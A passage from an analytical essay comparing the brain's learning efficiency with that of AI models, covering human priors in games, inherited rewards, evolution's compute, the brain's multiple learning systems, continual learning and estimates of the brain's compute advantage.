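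These results fit Zador's idea that a bottleneck keeps what is general and discards specifics. However, a 1.5-fold saving is tiny compared with the 100,000-fold difference in text. The compression is also far below the 600,000-fold that a list of the brain's connections would need, though Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method could compress larger networks much more. Their procedure also writes what each network learned back into the code. They admit this is biologically unrealistic, because an animal's learning doesn't rewrite its genes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version that stores a range of possible values for each connection rather than one value, which is closer to the randomness of real development.

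### Playing a game without the usual cues

A learner's prior is what it assumes or can already do before it sees the data. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on theirs. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then made other versions, most of which changed only how things looked. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys.

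| Change to the game | Minutes | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
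| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| All the visual cues about objects removed | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to nearly 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but with plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did.

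When the researchers removed all the visual cues together, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The paper reports an average time of 20 minutes in one place and over 20 in another. The average probably understates how hard the game was, because so many people gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay.

The altered versions might have been harder to see. To check this, the researchers trained a program to play similar versions of a smaller game. Removing recognisable objects, hiding them among decoys or disguising the platforms did not significantly affect it. But it needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because it used a convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

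The measured differences are too large to support the conclusion of one commenter on the LessWrong post that people's learning algorithm is much like ordinary ones. The commenter reasons that people's performance stops being impressive without their priors. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million, a 1,300-fold difference. Changing the textures raised the human figure to 6,500, which left a 600-fold difference. Even if people had slowed down 11-fold, as they did in the larger game without visual cues, the program would have needed about 120 times as many key presses.

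That remainder reflects more than the brain's learning algorithm. The players still knew how gravity and arrow keys worked, and the program used a 2017 method that newer ones would outperform. Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. When Dubey and colleagues put a princess on the screen and hid rewards elsewhere, people went straight to the princess and ended the game, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

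### Building the assumptions into a program

The reverse experiment is to give a program some of the assumptions people have. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a program built to play simple video games. EMPA starts with the assumptions that the world consists of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, that some of them chase or avoid others, and that things change when objects touch. It looks for the set of rules that best explains its observations, touches unfamiliar objects to find out what they do, and plans by simulating the rules it has inferred.

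The researchers compared it with 300 people on 90 games, using this measure of learning efficiency:

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

On 79 of the games, EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people. A standard learning program without these assumptions was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player has to push boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA and the typical person finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while the standard program needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and never finished the rest.

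EMPA's assumptions fit these games unusually well because it expresses its theories in the same language the designers used to write the games. For games with ten kinds of object, the language allows about 3.6e37 sets of rules, so identifying one takes only log2(3.6e37), or about 125 bits. EMPA also receives a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, so it doesn't have to learn to find objects in an image. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the built-in theories match the world less closely.

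EMPA needed both its assumptions and an algorithm that could use them. When the researchers removed its methods of exploring or planning, it failed at many more games, in some cases about as many as the standard program. One commenter on the LessWrong post takes the EMPA result as evidence that human efficiency comes mostly from prior assumptions, and that ordinary algorithms would do as well with the same ones. But nobody has shown that a large neural network given EMPA's assumptions would do as well.

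### Inborn or learned in childhood

Evolution explains people's quick learning only if their priors are inborn. Any priors a child learns from experience come from lifetime data, which the comparison with AI already includes.

People clearly learn some of the priors in these experiments after birth, such as that keys open doors and that the up arrow climbs a ladder. Tsividis and colleagues attribute human assumptions to evolution, development and culture together, and leave open where those assumptions ultimately come from.

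Dubey and colleagues review developmental studies that give approximate ages for the others. By two months, infants expect objects to move as connected wholes. At three to five months, they begin to group things by similarity. At about 18 months, they can tell a walkable step from a cliff, and at 18 to 24 months they can recognise individual objects quickly. The priors that appear earliest were also the most useful in the game, since players lost the most time when they couldn't tell where the objects were.

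This fits the view that a basic notion of objects is inborn and that children learn more specific knowledge on top of it, but doesn't prove it. A two-month-old has already been awake for several hundred hours and may have learned the notion in that time. In the chick experiment described earlier, networks with no inborn notion of an object learned to recognise one from views like those a newborn chick sees. An ability that appears late wasn't necessarily learned either, because some abilities may mature late, as adult teeth do.

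The best evidence comes from cases where learning could hardly have happened. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions evidence that human babies respond to face-like shapes before birth. These simple preferences could direct a baby's attention to people, but they don't contain much knowledge of what people are like.

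### Inherited rewards

Marblestone thinks evolution's choice of which errors the brain learns from mattered most. The LessWrong post describes his view using inborn rewards, such as those connected with hunger, pain, curiosity and other people's reactions. A reward function can be much shorter than the knowledge it helps a learner acquire. For example, a rule that rewards surprise doesn't have to describe what is surprising, and an interest in faces leads a baby to the people who will talk to it.

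The experiments give some evidence that curiosity helps programs learn. In Dubey's smaller game, where the only reward came at the end, a standard learning program was still far from finishing after 10 million steps. A program also rewarded for curiosity finished after about 4 million. The LessWrong post adds that a program with rewards for novelty beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari collection.

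But 4 million steps is still over a thousand times what people needed, so curiosity of this kind explains only a small part of the gap. The post also argues that engineers may rediscover curiosity easily but could need a long search to find finely tuned social rewards. Byrnes has written a great deal about reward functions, but according to the post, he seems to think the gap comes mostly from an undiscovered kind of model-based reinforcement learning. Neither Patel nor the post cites an experiment that gave an AI system a human-like range of rewards and measured how much data this saved, so Marblestone's view is plausible but largely untested.

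The genome could also contain a better learning rule, but the case for this is weaker. According to the post, rules suited to slow, noisy cells would probably have no advantage on computer chips. The post also notes that AI researchers have searched hard for better ways of adjusting parameters, yet leading laboratories still widely use Adam, a method more than ten years old.

### The cost of evolution's search

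If AI developers had to repeat evolution to find what it found, they would need an enormous amount of compute. Cotra estimated that all nervous systems in the history of life have performed about 1e41 FLOP. That is 1e17 times a brain's lifetime compute and 200 trillion times what xAI used for Grok 4. She gave this "evolution anchor" 10% of the weight in her forecast.

Few people think rediscovering the brain's design would take 1e41 FLOP. Evolution selected animals for leaving offspring, and most of the computation in her estimate took place in small creatures whose survival had little to do with intelligence. Evolution is also a very slow way to search, because it tests whole animals and the only feedback is how many offspring they leave. A developer can calculate how each parameter should change after every error, stop a failing experiment early, and copy ideas from existing brains, as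 with convolutional networks.

The later steps towards human intelligence may also have been small. Zador notes that the basic organisation of the cortex already existed about 100 million years ago, while modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago. He takes this as a sign that language and reasoning may be relatively easy to add to a brain like a mouse's.

The estimate isn't a strict upper limit, because a developer repeating evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings as well as their nervous systems. There is also a selection effect, because intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, however unlikely that was. Evolution's success on Earth therefore doesn't show that a second search of the same size would succeed. Both problems apply to literally rerunning evolution, which hardly anyone proposes.

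### Counting the inheritance as design or as data

Whether evolution explains the gap depends on how we classify what people inherit. Wiring rules, learning rules and reward functions are parts of a design for learning, which is an algorithm in the broadest sense. If evolution found a compact design that lets people learn from 200 million tokens, then the brain does have a better algorithm, and evolution explains where it came from. In that case, the first version's conclusion still holds for sample efficiency.

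If newborns already knew facts that AI has to learn from text, however, evolution's experience should count as earlier data on the human side of the comparison. The genome's capacity limits how much this could add. At four bits per token, the 64 megabytes of the genome that selection protects contain as much information as about 130 million tokens of text. Adding these to a person's 200 million tokens gives about 330 million.

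| How to count evolution | Human data, in tokens | Data for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| As design, so no extra data | 200 million | 100,000 times as much |
| As data, protected DNA only | 330 million | 60,000 times as much |
| As data, the whole genome | 1.75 billion | 11,000 times as much |
| As data, everything that every ancestor experienced | far more than 20 trillion | much less |

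Selection may have made a bit of DNA much more useful than a bit of ordinary text. But to explain the whole gap, each token's worth of protected DNA would have to replace about 150,000 tokens of text. An inherited fact is unlikely to replace that much text, though a good design rule might.

Only the last row reverses the conclusion. By that count, people have had far more data than AI, so the first version fails. But the count includes all the experience that went into the evolutionary search, most of which left no trace in the genome. Counting an AI model's data the same way would mean including every failed experiment in the history of machine learning, and the evolution of the people who ran the experiments and wrote the training text.

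Evolution's contribution should be counted as design if the question is whether there is a better way of learning for engineers to find. The small size of the genome also suggests that most of what people inherit for learning is design. If the question is only whether synapses follow a better learning rule than backpropagation, the other inherited parts of the design have to be set aside. Evolution could then explain much of the gap even if the synapses' rule is no better.

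Evolution makes the second version of the argument harder to answer. If people also start with useful knowledge or a good design, they have more help than the argument assumes, so it is even more surprising that they are not superhuman.

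## Checking whether the brain runs many different algorithms

People might perform better at any one task if the brain had fewer jobs. The brain has to see, hear, balance, remember and plan all at once, while a language model can use nearly all its parameters for text. If each job also needs its own kind of learning, AI could be far behind people because it lacks one or two kinds, even if its other methods are as good as the brain's.

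Nobody knows how many learning algorithms a brain has. Some researchers think the whole cortex runs one general algorithm, and others think the brain is a collection of specialised learners.

### One circuit repeated across the cortex

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle found that the cells in a narrow vertical column of cortex tend to respond to the same thing, such as touch on one patch of skin. In the 1970s he proposed that the whole cortex repeats the same basic circuit. On this view, the visual cortex differs from the auditory cortex mainly in where its signals come from and go to.

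Jeff Hawkins founded Numenta in 2005 to turn ideas like this into AI. Its chief technology officer, Subutai Ahmad, explains the company's "Thousand Brains" theory in the Microsoft Research podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?* He describes about 100,000 columns, each with perhaps 50,000 neurons. Each column receives a small part of the input, such as one degree of the visual field or a narrow range of sound frequencies, and learns its own model of the world. The columns then reach a shared interpretation by something like a vote. A transformer, by contrast, produces each token from a single internal state.

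The best evidence for a general algorithm comes from brains with unusual inputs. Researchers have rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which then developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In people blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes reading errors. So one area of cortex can learn at least part of another's function. But the ferrets' rewired cortex was less orderly than a normal visual cortex, which suggests that areas of cortex are not fully interchangeable.

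Recent maps of cell types are also consistent with this. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews atlases of the entire mouse brain, which classify millions of cells by the genes they use. The atlases show the greatest variety deep in the brain, in regions that control breathing, hunger and reflexes. Neuroscientists had expected the most variety in the cortex, and one estimated that it might have 1,000 cell types. The cortex and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types in different places, which suits the genome's limited capacity.

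The review is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Its evidence about algorithms is also indirect, because two circuits with the same cell types can compute different things if they are wired differently.

In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) argue that the cortex contains many kinds of building block rather than a single circuit. They compare these blocks to the basic instructions of a computer processor and propose that different regions combine them in different ways. They also point out that forty years of research had produced no agreement about what the supposed universal computation is, and little evidence that uniform designs could reproduce what the cortex does even in simple mammals.

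This objection was stronger in 2014 than it is now. Engineers have since trained transformers to produce text, pictures, music and robot movements, so one general design can learn very different tasks from different data. That removes one reason for thinking the cortex couldn't work this way, though it doesn't show that it does.

### Three kinds of teaching signal

The case for several algorithms is stronger outside the cortex. Doya (1999), in *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?*, proposed that three large parts of the brain each specialise in a different method of learning. The methods differ in what the learner finds out after each attempt.

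In supervised learning, the learner finds out what it got wrong and in which direction. For a simple network, the rule is:

change in a connection ∝ error × input on that connection

Doya assigns this method to the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and contains most of its neurons. The cerebellum's main cells, called Purkinje cells, each receive about 200,000 ordinary inputs and one input of another kind, called a climbing fibre. The climbing fibre fires only a few times a second, and it is best at signalling mistakes. In eye movements, for example, it fires when an image slips across the retina because the eye has moved by the wrong amount. If an ordinary input is active at the same time, its synapse weakens, so the cell gradually stops producing the output that led to the mistake.

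In reinforcement learning, the learner gets only a single number that indicates how well things went. It therefore learns to predict how much reward each situation will lead to, and corrects its predictions with this error:

reward error = reward now + g × predicted value now − predicted value a moment ago

The number g, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a monkey gets juice worth 1 that it didn't predict, the error is 1. When a light always comes on before the juice, the monkey learns to give the light a value of 1 (taking g as 1 for simplicity). The error then occurs when the light comes on, because the monkey can't predict the light, and the error at the juice is 1 − 1 = 0.

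Cells that release the chemical dopamine behave much like this. They fire when an animal gets an unexpected reward or a cue that predicts one. They send signals to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. A burst of dopamine there can determine whether recently active synapses strengthen or weaken. The match between the formula and recordings from these cells is among the best evidence that the brain uses a particular learning algorithm.

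In unsupervised learning, the learner gets no feedback and looks for regularities in its input. Doya assigns this kind of learning to the cortex because experience changes what cortical cells respond to, and synapses between these cells strengthen when both cells are active together. This is the least certain of the three assignments, since many other learning rules would also fit these facts.

Doya does not claim that each part has its own kind of task. Moving an arm uses all three, and the cerebellum also contributes to thinking. *The primate cortico-cerebellar system* (Ramnani, 2006) argues that the cerebellum's wiring is so uniform that it probably processes information in the same way wherever that information comes from.

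Later findings don't fit Doya's division neatly. Recordings in mice have found reward signals in climbing fibres, which in his scheme should carry only errors. Bostan and Strick (2018), in *The basal ganglia and the cerebellum*, review evidence that these two systems are linked by pathways below the cortex, although anatomists had thought they communicated only through it. The brain probably does learn in several ways, but each may involve more than one region.

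### Fast and slow memory

The hippocampus appears to add another kind of learning. People with damage there lose recent memories but can keep old ones. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) explains this by proposing that the hippocampus records an event quickly, by changing its own synapses. It later reactivates the memory in the cortex, whose synapses change a little each time. After enough repetitions, the cortex can recall the event without the hippocampus.

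The researchers based their explanation on a weakness of artificial networks. They taught a small network facts about animals and plants, then taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but lost much of what it knew about other birds and fish, because all the facts share the same connections. AI researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. When they mixed the penguin with the old facts, the network learned slowly but kept what it already knew. A brain with a fast store can remember the penguin today and blend it into its general knowledge over the following weeks.

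The cortex can sometimes learn quickly. In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) revised the theory to allow for fast changes in the cortex when new information fits what the learner already knows. They also suggested that the hippocampus replays important memories more often, which would let an animal learn more from a dangerous event than its rarity would otherwise allow.

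A language model has something like both stores, with slowly learned general knowledge in its parameters and recent facts in its prompt or saved notes. But it doesn't transfer the recent facts into its parameters, because those normally stay fixed after release.

### One learner with many teachers

Byrnes takes a position between the two pictures in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026. He thinks more than 90% of the brain by volume is useless to a newborn at first and becomes useful only through learning. By his figures, the cortex and the striatum (which receives most of the input to the basal ganglia) make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum about 10%. The rest is mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, which work from birth, run reflexes and supply many of the signals the other parts learn from. In the next post of his series, *Two subsystems*,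 he calls the parts that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem and the rest the Steering Subsystem.

Byrnes is confident that the whole cortex runs more or less one algorithm, with different settings, wiring and training signals in different places. His best argument comes from anatomy. Some regions of cortex have three layers of cells and others six, but the structure changes gradually between them. Two unrelated algorithms could hardly blend like that. A programmer can gradually change the size of a neural network's layers, but can't turn a program for sorting lists into one for solving logic puzzles through small steps that each produce a useful program. Byrnes also expects the striatum and the cerebellum to each have one algorithm of its own.

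Studies of newborns fit Byrnes's division, since some researchers conclude that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eyes, face or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year. But a cortex that is useless at birth could still contain many different learning algorithms. Byrnes acknowledges this, saying that even 50,000 would be compatible with learning from scratch. He also admits that his confidence comes mostly from finding satisfying explanations for many facts while assuming he was right, which is not an independent test. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum would probably disagree with him about how much the cortex has to learn.

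Marblestone has held a related view since 2016, when he proposed that evolution gave different parts of the cortex different training signals. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, he cites as evidence the fruit fly's roughly 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its learning centre. Part of the disagreement between the two pictures is about what to call an algorithm. If every compartment changes its synapses by the same rule, the fly has one algorithm when the word means a learning rule, but about 20 when it means a training recipe, which includes the errors a network learns from.

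Stronger claims that the brain runs many different algorithms need more evidence than they usually get. The forum post *Why Brains Beat AI* suggests that the brain has thousands of information-processing mechanisms that AI lacks. Many of these could be ways of keeping slow, fragile cells working, which a computer doesn't need.

### How the brain divides its resources

The brain has to divide its synapses among many jobs, whether or not its parts use different algorithms. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (Beren, 2022) compared those parts with the AI models of the time, counting 1,000 synapses per cortical neuron and one parameter per synapse.

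| Part or job | Share of the cortex | Beren's estimate, parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 6% | 400 to 700 billion |
| Vision | about 30% | 3 to 5 trillion |
| Hearing | about 7% | 700 billion to 1 trillion |
| Cerebellum | – | 500 billion to 1 trillion |
| Whole brain | – | 10 to 30 trillion |

For language, Beren counts Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which together cover about 3 of the roughly 50 areas on a standard map of the cortex. This gives a number close to the 540 billion parameters of PaLM, then one of the largest language models. Beren concludes that the brain looks like 10 to 15 specialised models with fast connections between them.

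The language figure is too low even on Beren's own assumptions. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and 6% of that is 960 million, not 400 to 700 million, which gives nearly a trillion parameters. AI Impacts' count of 180 to 320 trillion synapses is roughly ten times Beren's total for the brain. If the language areas have a proportional share of the larger number, they have about 10 trillion synapses, which is close to the sizes people guess for frontier models in 2026. The parts of the brain that handle language may therefore be about as large as a current language model, but not clearly much larger.

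The division also reduces the compute available for language. If compute is spread evenly, language gets 6% of a lifetime's 1e24 FLOP, or 6e22. With plentiful text, the corrected Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 2.05 for the best use of that compute and 1.96 for the best use of the whole budget. It predicts 2.01 for GPT-3. So if the brain's algorithms were only as good as current AI's, its language areas should be slightly worse than GPT-3 at predicting text, even with as much text as they could use. This makes it much less surprising that people aren't better with words, and it weakens the second version of the argument, which treats the brain as one network devoted to whatever task we choose.

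This doesn't help the first version in the same way. A person's 200 million tokens reach the language areas however the rest of the brain is divided, so the gap in words stays at 100,000-fold. The gap in compute grows, because xAI used about 8,000 times as much compute for Grok 4 as the language areas use in a lifetime.

Still, it's unfair to compare a whole language model with 6% of a brain. Language models also do arithmetic, write programs and plan, and people use other brain regions for much of that. Some people with severe damage to their language areas can hardly speak or understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic and play chess. The comparison should therefore include more than 6% of the brain, though nobody knows how much more.

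It is also unclear whether one synapse is equivalent to one parameter across different tasks. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper transcribed speech with close to human accuracy in 2022. By Beren's figure, it had 1.2 billion parameters, 600 to 800 times fewer than Beren's estimate for the auditory cortex. Either the auditory cortex uses its synapses wastefully or it does much more than transcribe speech. People also recognise voices, locate noises and follow music, so the second explanation probably accounts for some of the difference.

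### What one missing component can do

If a task needs several functions, being bad at one of them can make a learner look bad at the whole task. Suppose that running a project for six months takes general knowledge, planning and lasting memory, and that a failure in any of them ruins it. If the failures are independent, the chance of success is:

success = knowledge × planning × memory

Suppose a person is 90% reliable at each of knowledge, planning and memory. An AI system is just as good at knowledge and planning, but its memory works only 10% of the time. Assume that every tenfold increase in training compute halves the system's failures in knowledge and planning but doesn't improve its memory.

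| System | Knowledge | Planning | Memory | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 90% | 10% | 8.1% |
| AI, 10 times the compute | 95% | 95% | 10% | 9.0% |
| AI, 100 times the compute | 97.5% | 97.5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| AI, 1,000 times the compute | 98.75% | 98.75% | 10% | 9.8% |
| AI, original compute, working memory system | 90% | 90% | 90% | 72.9% |
| Person | 90% | 90% | 90% | 72.9% |

The AI started out equal to the person in two of the three functions, and adding the third would close the whole gap without any extra compute. But a thousandfold increase in compute hardly improved the AI's success rate, so someone who saw only the success rates might wrongly conclude that the brain's algorithms were more than a thousand times better.

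Henry Molaison's case shows how much one missing function can matter. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, he had an above-average IQ and could hold a conversation, but he couldn't form lasting memories of new events and needed care for the rest of his life. He could still learn some physical skills, such as tracing a star seen only in a mirror, and he improved at this from day to day without remembering having done it before. A short reasoning test would have missed his main disability, and so would most AI benchmarks.

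Other patients' cases suggest that a missing component can matter less than expected. Some children whose hippocampus was damaged very early in life have severe trouble remembering daily events, but they attended ordinary schools and learned to read, speak and recall facts at close to average levels. The cortex may be able to learn facts without a fast memory store if it has years to do so. Byrnes makes a similar point about the cerebellum. Some people lack one entirely, yet live independently and hold down a job.

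GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the closest thing to this experiment on an AI system. At low reasoning effort, switching from the Standard harness to the one that preserves the model's reasoning raised its score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Maximum effort raised the Standard score to 62.7%, so unlike in the toy case, more computation made up for part of the missing memory, perhaps because the model could work out again what it had lost.

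If functions differ this much, no single number describes the brain's advantage. On a task that needs only knowledge and planning, the AI in the example succeeds 81% of the time, as often as the person, so neither has an advantage. On a task that also needs memory, no amount of compute raises the AI above 10%, so the brain's advantage is unlimited. An average over many tasks would mostly reflect how many of them needed memory. The first version's conclusion also narrows to the claim that the brain has an algorithm for lasting memory that the AI lacks, while the brain's other algorithms may be no better.

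### How many components AI already has

Frontier AI systems are not single algorithms either. Developers combine several methods, and most of the kinds of learning described above have a counterpart.

| Kind of learning | Suggested part of the brain | Counterpart in AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Finding regularities without a teacher | Cortex | Predicting the next token |
| Correcting specific errors | Cerebellum | Training on worked examples |
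| Learning from reward | Basal ganglia | Reinforcement learning |
| Remembering single events quickly | Hippocampus | The prompt, saved notes and document search |
| Moving new memories into general knowledge | Hippocampus and cortex together | No standard counterpart after release |

The match in the first row is loose, because the text supplies right answers for next-token prediction. AI systems can also search many possible solutions and use tools such as calculators and web browsers. In 2024, *Lost in translation* recommended sparsity, modularity, internal states and interactive learning for language models. Mixture-of-experts models already have some sparsity and modularity, and training by trial and reward is a form of interactive learning.

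So AI, like the brain, uses several different algorithms, and few of the brain's functions are clearly missing from it. The most obvious is learning that continues after release, and another may be broad world models for practising in imagination. The difference may lie more in how the methods work together, because a brain uses all of its kinds of learning all the time, while developers apply theirs in stages and then stop.

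### Similar activity in language models and brains

If language models and brains represent language in similar ways, that would be evidence that AI already uses something like the brain's method for at least one job. To test this, researchers record a person's brain activity while the person reads or listens to a text, and run the same text through a model. They fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the model's internal numbers, then check its predictions on text that wasn't used to fit it. The accuracy of these predictions is often called a brain score.

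*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tracked these scores in models of eight sizes, at 34 points during training on 300 billion tokens. The scores rose mostly as the models learned the rules of language. They were less closely linked to world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving later in training. Larger models were not reliably more brain-like. These results support the idea that the brain's language areas do only part of what a language model does, and that people reason and store much of their knowledge in other parts of the brain.

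A high brain score can also be misleading. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes models trained only on written text that could predict activity in the auditory cortex. Longer written words usually have more speech sounds, so a model that tracks word length can predict how the auditory cortex responds to speech. When Toneva's group removed the information about word length from a model, it could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

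Toneva's group has also trained language models further on brain recordings of people listening to stories. These models predicted brain activity better even for new people and new stories, so they had learned more than the quirks of one recording. But the gain also shows that ordinary training had left differences between the models and the brain that further training could reduce.

Even if the similarity is real, we would learn little from it about how either system learns. Two networks can learn to detect edges in photographs using different learning rules, and one may need a thousand times as many pictures as the other. Brain scores compare what two systems have learned. They don't measure how much compute and data each system needed to learn it, which is what the argument is about.

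### Adding lasting memory

Microsoft Research's podcast illustrates continual learning with a basement step that has always been a few inches off. If you fix it, you will stumble the next time you go down because you expect the old height, but by the third or fourth time you hardly notice. Ahmad adds that people make such changes without disturbing everything else they know. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that no current AI can learn fully continuously, but that many AI researchers doubt this is necessary, since a large enough model may already know enough.

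Several groups have tried to let models keep learning without catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a large set of memory slots and updated only the slots that the model used much more for a new fact than for ordinary text. To measure forgetting, they asked the model questions on other subjects. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training on the new facts, by 71% after a common method that changes fewer parameters, and by 11% with the memory slots. The model learned just as many of the new facts with the memory slots.

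In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a model write notes on the implications of a passage, then trained it on those notes. They rewarded it for notes that led to better answers without the passage in the prompt. Its accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But when it was trained on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

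*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) describes a way to transfer what a model learns from its prompt into its parameters. A model usually does better with a worked example in its prompt, so the researchers used the model with the example to teach the same model to do without it. In their tests, one model learned several skills in sequence with much less forgetting than ordinary training caused. In McClelland's theory, the hippocampus plays roughly the same teaching role for the cortex.

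All three methods adjust parameters by backpropagation, so at least part of the missing function doesn't require a new learning rule. But the experiments are small, and learning a set of facts or a few skills is much easier than learning a job over six months, when nobody marks which of the day's events are worth remembering. To let a model learn from its users, a company that serves millions of people would also have to store and run a different set of changes for each of them, or decide whose experiences should alter the version everyone uses. Current models' inability to learn on the job may therefore be due partly to the way companies deploy them, so a demonstration with a single user would be a better test of the algorithms.

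## Putting a size on the advantage and judging what follows

A missing function such as lasting memory can put AI far behind people on one task and hardly matter on another, so we have to estimate the brain's advantage one ability at a time. For compute, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an ability and a human standard, such as a typical adult or an expert.
2. Find the training compute AI needed to reach that standard, or a forecast of what it will need.
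3. Divide by the brain's lifetime compute, counting only the share of the brain that the ability uses.
4. Divide again by an allowance for evolution. The allowance is 1 if everything people inherit counts as design, and higher if some of it counts as learning done in advance.

As a formula:

brain's advantage = AI's training compute / (lifetime compute × share of brain × allowance for evolution)

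This is an advantage in compute efficiency, because the AI may use as much data as it likes.

The brain's advantage is easy to estimate for exam questions because AI has already reached the standard. DeepSeek's R1 matched the average expert on MMLU after about 3.3e24 FLOP of training. If exams use 30% of the brain and the allowance for evolution is 3, the brain's advantage is 3.3e24 / (1e24 × 0.3 × 3), or about 4. Even this overstates the advantage, since nobody is an expert in all 57 subjects.

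### A worked estimate for AI research

Most published estimates are about a harder ability, doing AI research as well as human experts. The low column uses values that make the brain's advantage small, and the high column uses values that make it large.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for AI to match experts, FLOP | 1e27 | 1e28 | 1e29 |
| Brain's lifetime compute, FLOP | 1e26 | 1e24 | 1e22 |
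| Share of the brain involved | 100% | 30% | 6% |
| Allowance for evolution | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Brain's advantage | 1 | 11,000 | 170 million |

The low value for training compute, 1e27, assumes that models of about today's largest size would be enough. The central value comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, and the high value from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). The values for lifetime compute cover Carlsmith's mechanistic range. The lowest share of the brain counts only the language areas. An allowance of 10 treats the whole genome as text a person has already learned from, which would multiply a person's data by about nine.

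Lifetime compute affects the result most. This table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values:

| Input changed | Brain's advantage | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime compute | 110 to 1.1 million | 10,000-fold |
| AI's training compute | 1,100 to 110,000 | 100-fold |
| Share of the brain | 3,300 to 56,000 | 17-fold |
| Allowance for evolution | 3,300 to 33,000 | 10-fold |

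The extremes of 1 and 170 million require all four inputs to be off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a more reasonable range is about 50 to 3 million. If we count evolution's entire search, which Cotra estimates at 1e41 FLOP, AI is instead trillions of times more efficient than evolution and the brain together.

The estimate also depends heavily on the ability chosen. Moving from exam questions to AI research raises the central estimate from 4 to 11,000. The exam figure comes from an existing model, while the research figure depends on a forecast. For a skill such as open-ended work with a robot, nobody has a good figure for the second step.

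### How Forethought gets five orders of magnitude

Forethought is a research organisation that studies how AI might speed up its own development. Its March 2025 note assumes that training compute will grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which puts GPT-6 at 1e29 FLOP. If each of GPT-6's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 will match a person's capability after using 100,000 times as much training compute as the person, which is the gap of five orders of magnitude. In August, Davidson and Houlden assumed 1e28 FLOP instead and estimated a gap of four orders of magnitude, with a range of two to six.

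In both papers, the figure comes from dividing a chosen training budget for human-level AI by 1e24, not from measuring the brain's algorithms. The gap is therefore only as reliable as the chosen budget.

The assumption of 1e29 FLOP looks too high for 2026. Grok 4, the largest known training run, used 200 times less, and the outside guess of 1.3e27 for Claude Mythos 5 is 77 times less. OpenAI has released GPT-6 but has not published its training compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from the Mythos guess, it will reach 1e28 in a little over a year and 1e29 in nearly three. A future human-level model could still need 1e29, since current agents do poorly at open-ended research. But if 1.3e27 turned out to be enough, the gap would be about three orders of magnitude instead of five.

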